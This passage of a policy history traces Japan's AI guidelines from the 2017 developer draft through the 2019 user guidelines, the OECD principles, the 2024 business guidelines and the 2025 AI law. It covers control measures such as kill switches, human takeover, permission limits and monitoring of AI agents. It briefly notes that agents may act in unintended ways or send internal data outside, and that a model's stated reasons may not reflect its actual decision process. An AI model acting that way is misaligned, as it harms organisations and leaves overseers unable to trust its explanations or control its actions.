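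The Conference refused some requests to narrow the guidelines. One respondent wanted them to cover only non-autonomous AI, which was already in wide use. The Conference replied that AI was developing faster than expected and that principles under discussion in Europe and the United States took autonomous systems into account. It still relied on the network idea when it refused to exempt AI with limited functions, arguing that such systems could do much more once they were linked.

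Critics also argued that developers could not contain every risk, because much depended on how people used AI. The Conference accepted this and promised to work on guidance for users as well, which the secretariat had already suggested as a second pillar.

### Turin and Paris

The G7 ministers met in Turin in September 2017, two months after the draft appeared. They recognised the need for further discussion but did not adopt the nine principles. This was a modest success for a text that the Conference had published "for International Discussions".

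The OECD mattered more to the plan because the secretariat had designed the guidelines to fit one of the organisation's recommendations. The secretariat had also scheduled a joint forum with the OECD. The OECD held a conference on AI in Paris in October 2017 but did not turn the Japanese draft into a recommendation there. It adopted its own AI principles only in 2019.

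## From the 2019 user guidelines to Japan's AI rules in 2026

The Conference had promised its critics guidance for users as well as developers. It explained in *報告書 2019（案）*, its draft report for 2019, that users needed guidance because an AI that learns from data can keep changing after its developer hands it over, so some of the risk depends on the people who run it. The Conference published draft principles in July 2018. A smaller group under Susumu Hirano of Chuo University then worked out the details, and the Utilization Guidelines came out on 9 August 2019.

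The Conference wrote the guidelines for companies that offer AI services, businesses and public bodies that use AI in their work, consumers, and anyone who supplies training data. Most of the advice is for professionals. In the ministry's commentary on the guidelines, the Conference "expected" businesses to do things that it called only "desirable" for consumers.

Some members had argued that a company that buys a finished AI product and knows little about it is much like a consumer. The Conference still counted such a company as a business, but accepted that it might only be able to ask the developer or provider to act. By contrast, a consumer who trains an AI at home might need to take as much care as a developer.

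The ten principles cover proper use, training data, collaboration between systems, safety, security, privacy, dignity and autonomy, fairness, transparency and accountability. The Conference added in a footnote to the draft report that a business might one day have to explain why it was not using AI, if society had come to expect businesses to use it.

### When a person should decide

The Conference dealt with people's role mainly under proper use. It wanted users to keep to a proper scope and method, with a suitable division of roles between people and AI systems and among the users themselves. Where "necessary and possible", a person was to decide whether and how to use an AI's judgement. The Conference suggested weighing:

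- the rights and interests of the people affected, and what they want
- how reliable the AI's judgement is compared with a person's
- whether a person has time to judge
- how much ability one can expect of that person
- how much protection the matter needs, for example whether it is one person's application or a mass of them

These criteria are sensible, but they can conflict, and the Conference did not rank them. For example, when a self-driving car is about to hit someone, a life may be at stake, but a person has no time to judge.

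Under the principle of fairness, the Conference gave more reasons to involve a person, such as when a decision needs a justification people can accept. One of its examples was staff appraisal, where employees expect an explanation.

The Conference also recognized that people who approve an AI's decisions may stop disagreeing with them. It recommended settling beforehand which points a person must judge, with the help of explanations from the AI. It also suggested checking the AI's answer with a second AI, or changing the input slightly to see how the output changes.

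The Conference wanted it to be clear who was responsible before, during and after a machine handed control to a person. Providers were to explain the procedure to users in advance and give them any training they needed. This addresses the problem of drivers losing the skill to take over, which the 2016 controllability principle had left unresolved.

### Controllability under other headings

None of the ten principles in the 2019 user guidelines is called controllability. The Conference spread the parts of control over other principles instead. The 2017 Draft Guidelines still had a controllability principle for developers, and the Conference wanted companies to consult both documents.

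| Part of control | Principle in 2019 |
|---|---|
| A person decides or takes over | Proper use, fairness |
| Stopping a system, disconnecting it or restoring an earlier version | Safety, security |
| Preventing harm when an AI behaves unexpectedly | Safety |
| Avoiding loss of control through links with other AI | Collaboration |
| Keeping records of inputs and outputs | Transparency |

The Conference listed a kill switch and disconnection among the first responses to an accident, but added "where possible" to each. It also included a diagram of a care robot with a design that depends less on controlling the AI itself. The AI handles only basic control, while other systems in the same control unit manage speed and emergency stops. This design is good when nobody can guarantee that the AI will behave safely, though it suits a robot better than software that gives bad advice.

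The collaboration principle keeps most of the 2016 group's concern with networks. The Conference warned that an AI could become uncontrollable by connecting to others over the internet. A fault at one company might spread through the whole system, interactions might become too complex to analyse, or many AI systems might make the same decision and stop a market from working. At home, an update to one appliance could make it conflict with the robot butler that manages the others.

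Providers and business users were to analyse such risks, share their findings with the companies whose systems they connected to, and plan a response. This could work between two companies, but it leaves nobody responsible for a fault that spreads through the systems of twenty.

### The Social Principles and the OECD

The Cabinet Office was preparing principles at the same time, and the government adopted them as the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI on 29 March 2019. According to the Conference's draft report, they are based on dignity, diversity and sustainability. The seven principles are human-centredness; education; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation.

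These principles are for society as a whole, especially lawmakers and officials, so they include fair competition and innovation, which a single user can do little about. Developers and businesses were to write their own rules, and the Conference offered its two sets of guidelines as a reference. Neither controllability nor collaboration between AI systems is among the seven headings. The principles were meant to bring about Society 5.0, the Cabinet's vision, rather than the Wisdom Network Society.

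In May 2019 the OECD adopted its AI Principles as a Council recommendation, the form the Conference's secretariat had in mind in 2016. The five principles for organisations and people working with AI cover inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD also made recommendations to governments.

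The Conference claimed much of the credit in its draft report, writing that Japan's proposal at the 2016 G7 meeting had prompted the OECD's work and that the Conference had actively contributed to the draft recommendation. It added that Sudo and Hirano belonged to the OECD's expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and that members of Hirano's group had discussed the experts' draft with OECD staff in Tokyo on 1 February 2019.

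This is good evidence of participation, but it comes from the Conference, an interested party. The Conference identified no wording in the OECD text that came from Japan. The Tokyo workshop also took place only eight days before the expert group's last meeting, which left little time for large changes.

Comparing the texts does not settle whether the Japanese principles influenced the OECD's. Both include transparency, security and accountability, but other bodies, including the European Commission's expert group, were using similar ideas by 2019. The more distinctive Japanese ideas are harder to find in the OECD principles, which include none on connecting AI systems to each other and none called controllability. The OECD's 2019 text mentions "capacity for human determination" as a safeguard, but the OECD added only in 2024 that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission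 systems that risk causing undue harm.

Japan very likely helped put AI principles on the OECD's agenda, and its experts took part in the drafting. The stronger claim, that Japan's drafts shaped the OECD's wording, has not been substantiated.

### One set of guidelines for business

By 2022 Japanese companies had three sets of official guidelines to consult, two from the Conference and one on governance from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. In May 2023 the government's AI Strategy Council called for "guardrails" against AI's risks alongside the promotion of AI (Iino 2024, *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*). The two ministries responded by merging and updating all three documents.

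The two ministries published the result, the AI Guidelines for Business, on 19 April 2024. Their *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024) describes how they used the Conference and an economy ministry panel to gather views from industry, academia and civil society. The Conference had written two of the three original documents, but was now one of two main advisory bodies.

The ministries addressed developers, providers and business users, but not consumers. Their ten common guidelines are human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. This list is close to the Cabinet Office's, with safety added. The ministries cover controllability under safety instead of giving it its own heading. They ask businesses to keep AI controllable by people, with monitoring and intervention as needed. The amount of control needed depends on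 the AI's purpose and how much harm it could do. Under human-centredness, businesses should respect people's autonomy and guard against AI that manipulates people's decisions or emotions.

Among companies that answered a survey in autumn 2025, 81% knew of the guidelines and 46% had used them in their AI governance, according to the ministry's slides on the year's work. At a meeting on 12 March 2026, Toshiya Jitsuzumi, a longtime member of the Conference, cautioned that the survey had gone to the guidelines' main target companies, all of which would ideally be using the document, according to the ministry's minutes, *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026). An official agreed that the choice of IT industry groups had raised the awareness figure.

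### The AI law of 2025

Parliament passed an AI law on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The law promotes the development and use of AI and sets no fines for businesses that don't comply. The government issued guidance under Article 13 on 19 December 2025 that encourages everyone involved to take voluntary measures. Four days later the Cabinet adopted a Basic Plan to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

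The AI Guidelines for Business remain soft law, but the new law gives them more weight. Hirano told the March meeting that the guidelines had a very important role under the government's guidance. He also pointed to Article 7, under which businesses that use AI "must cooperate" with official measures, while research bodies and the public need only try to. The government had told parliament that businesses, too, only had to try, but Hirano thought the wording made their duty clearly heavier.

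The guidelines could matter more in court. Soichiro Kozuka, a law professor in Hirano's group, said that developers of self-driving cars were very worried about civil and even criminal liability. He argued that developers who had followed socially accepted procedures should not count as negligent, and that the guidelines could describe those procedures. Hirano agreed, explaining that the Civil Code does not define negligence, so courts judge it by the general rules of society, and the guidelines could become one of those rules. He added that courts had yet to build up case law in this new field. If they adopt the guidelines as a standard, judges will have to decide how much control was "needed", which the ministries left open.

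Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had presented the eight principles at Takamatsu ten years before, soon asked for a fuller version of the Basic Plan by summer 2026. According to a Cabinet Office discussion paper, she wanted it to include investment targets, institutional reform, training and a data strategy. When the government put a draft out for comment in June, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained that it had less than a week to respond and asked for about a month.

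### The Conference and AI agents

The Conference still exists. The ministry's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第31回） AIガバナンス検討会（第27回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) records a meeting held by e-mail that autumn, and members met online in March 2026. The Conference now approves important decisions, while Hirano's group does most of the work on the business guidelines. The ministry's member list for 7 August 2026 still has Sudo as chair and includes Murai, who led the 2015 study group.

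The term "AI network society" is now used mainly in the Conference's name. In the March minutes, AI networking appears only in the names of expert bodies. Members talked about "agentic AI", "guardrails", "alignment" and keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in an AI's decisions. Some of these terms are new names for old concerns. Alignment, for example, means making AI act in line with human intentions and values, which covers much of what the 2016 group called motivation control.

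The ministries published version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 31 March 2026, and the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) still described it as the latest version in July. In slides on the planned changes, the ministries define an AI agent as a system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. They warn that agents may act in unintended ways, send internal data to outside systems, and be harder to control because of their complex structure.

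The remedies include giving agents the fewest permissions they need, restricting which tools and systems they can connect to, checking records of their actions, and building in human judgement. Restricting permissions and connections is capability control, although it isn't called that. A member of the economy ministry's panel had also suggested separating the environment in which an agent runs, according to the panel's February minutes. At its March meeting, the panel heard a request for basic principles on dividing responsibility between agents and people. The 2016 group had asked a similar question, about how to allocate control rights, and left it open.

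The ministries also planned to warn developers that when a large language model gives reasons for a decision, it is producing plausible text, not describing how it reached the decision. This weakens one of the Conference's answers from 2019, because a person who uses the AI's explanation to decide whether to overrule it may be relying on an inaccurate account.

Version 1.2 was to include much less about agentic AI. Following an OECD report of February 2026, Hiroshi Nakagawa, a member of Hirano's group, used the term for several agents that divide up a large goal and pursue it together. This is close to what the 2016 group meant by AI systems working as a network. The ministries planned only a footnote and a mention that risks could grow, and left the definition and specific risks to later years. Their caution is understandable while the terms are still being defined, but Sudo expected agentic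 AI to require a serious response before the end of 2026.

Sudo again used cars as his example. He expected connected cars to start communicating with one another through agentic AI, which would affect city planning and the law. Nakagawa added that such cars would share the road with human drivers for a long time, and that insurance and traffic rules would have to change as the mix changed. He thought the same would be true of people and AI agents in general.

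Companies may not know which AI systems they depend on. Hiroaki Sakuma of the AI Governance Association, an industry body, reported that about 90% of companies in a survey could not tell whether their partners and suppliers were using AI. The figure is rough because the association approached 115 member companies and received only 47 valid answers. Companies that had done more about governance were more likely to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

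According to the ministry's March minutes, Sudo had heard similar accounts in November 2025 from people at Japanese and American companies that use AI agents. They said individual employees were running several agents to speed up their work, while their managers could not see what was going on. Many thought that a black box was forming within and between companies. These accounts suggest that companies are losing track of what the AI they depend on is doing, but they don't show whether the systems cause harm by interacting, as the 2016 group had expected.
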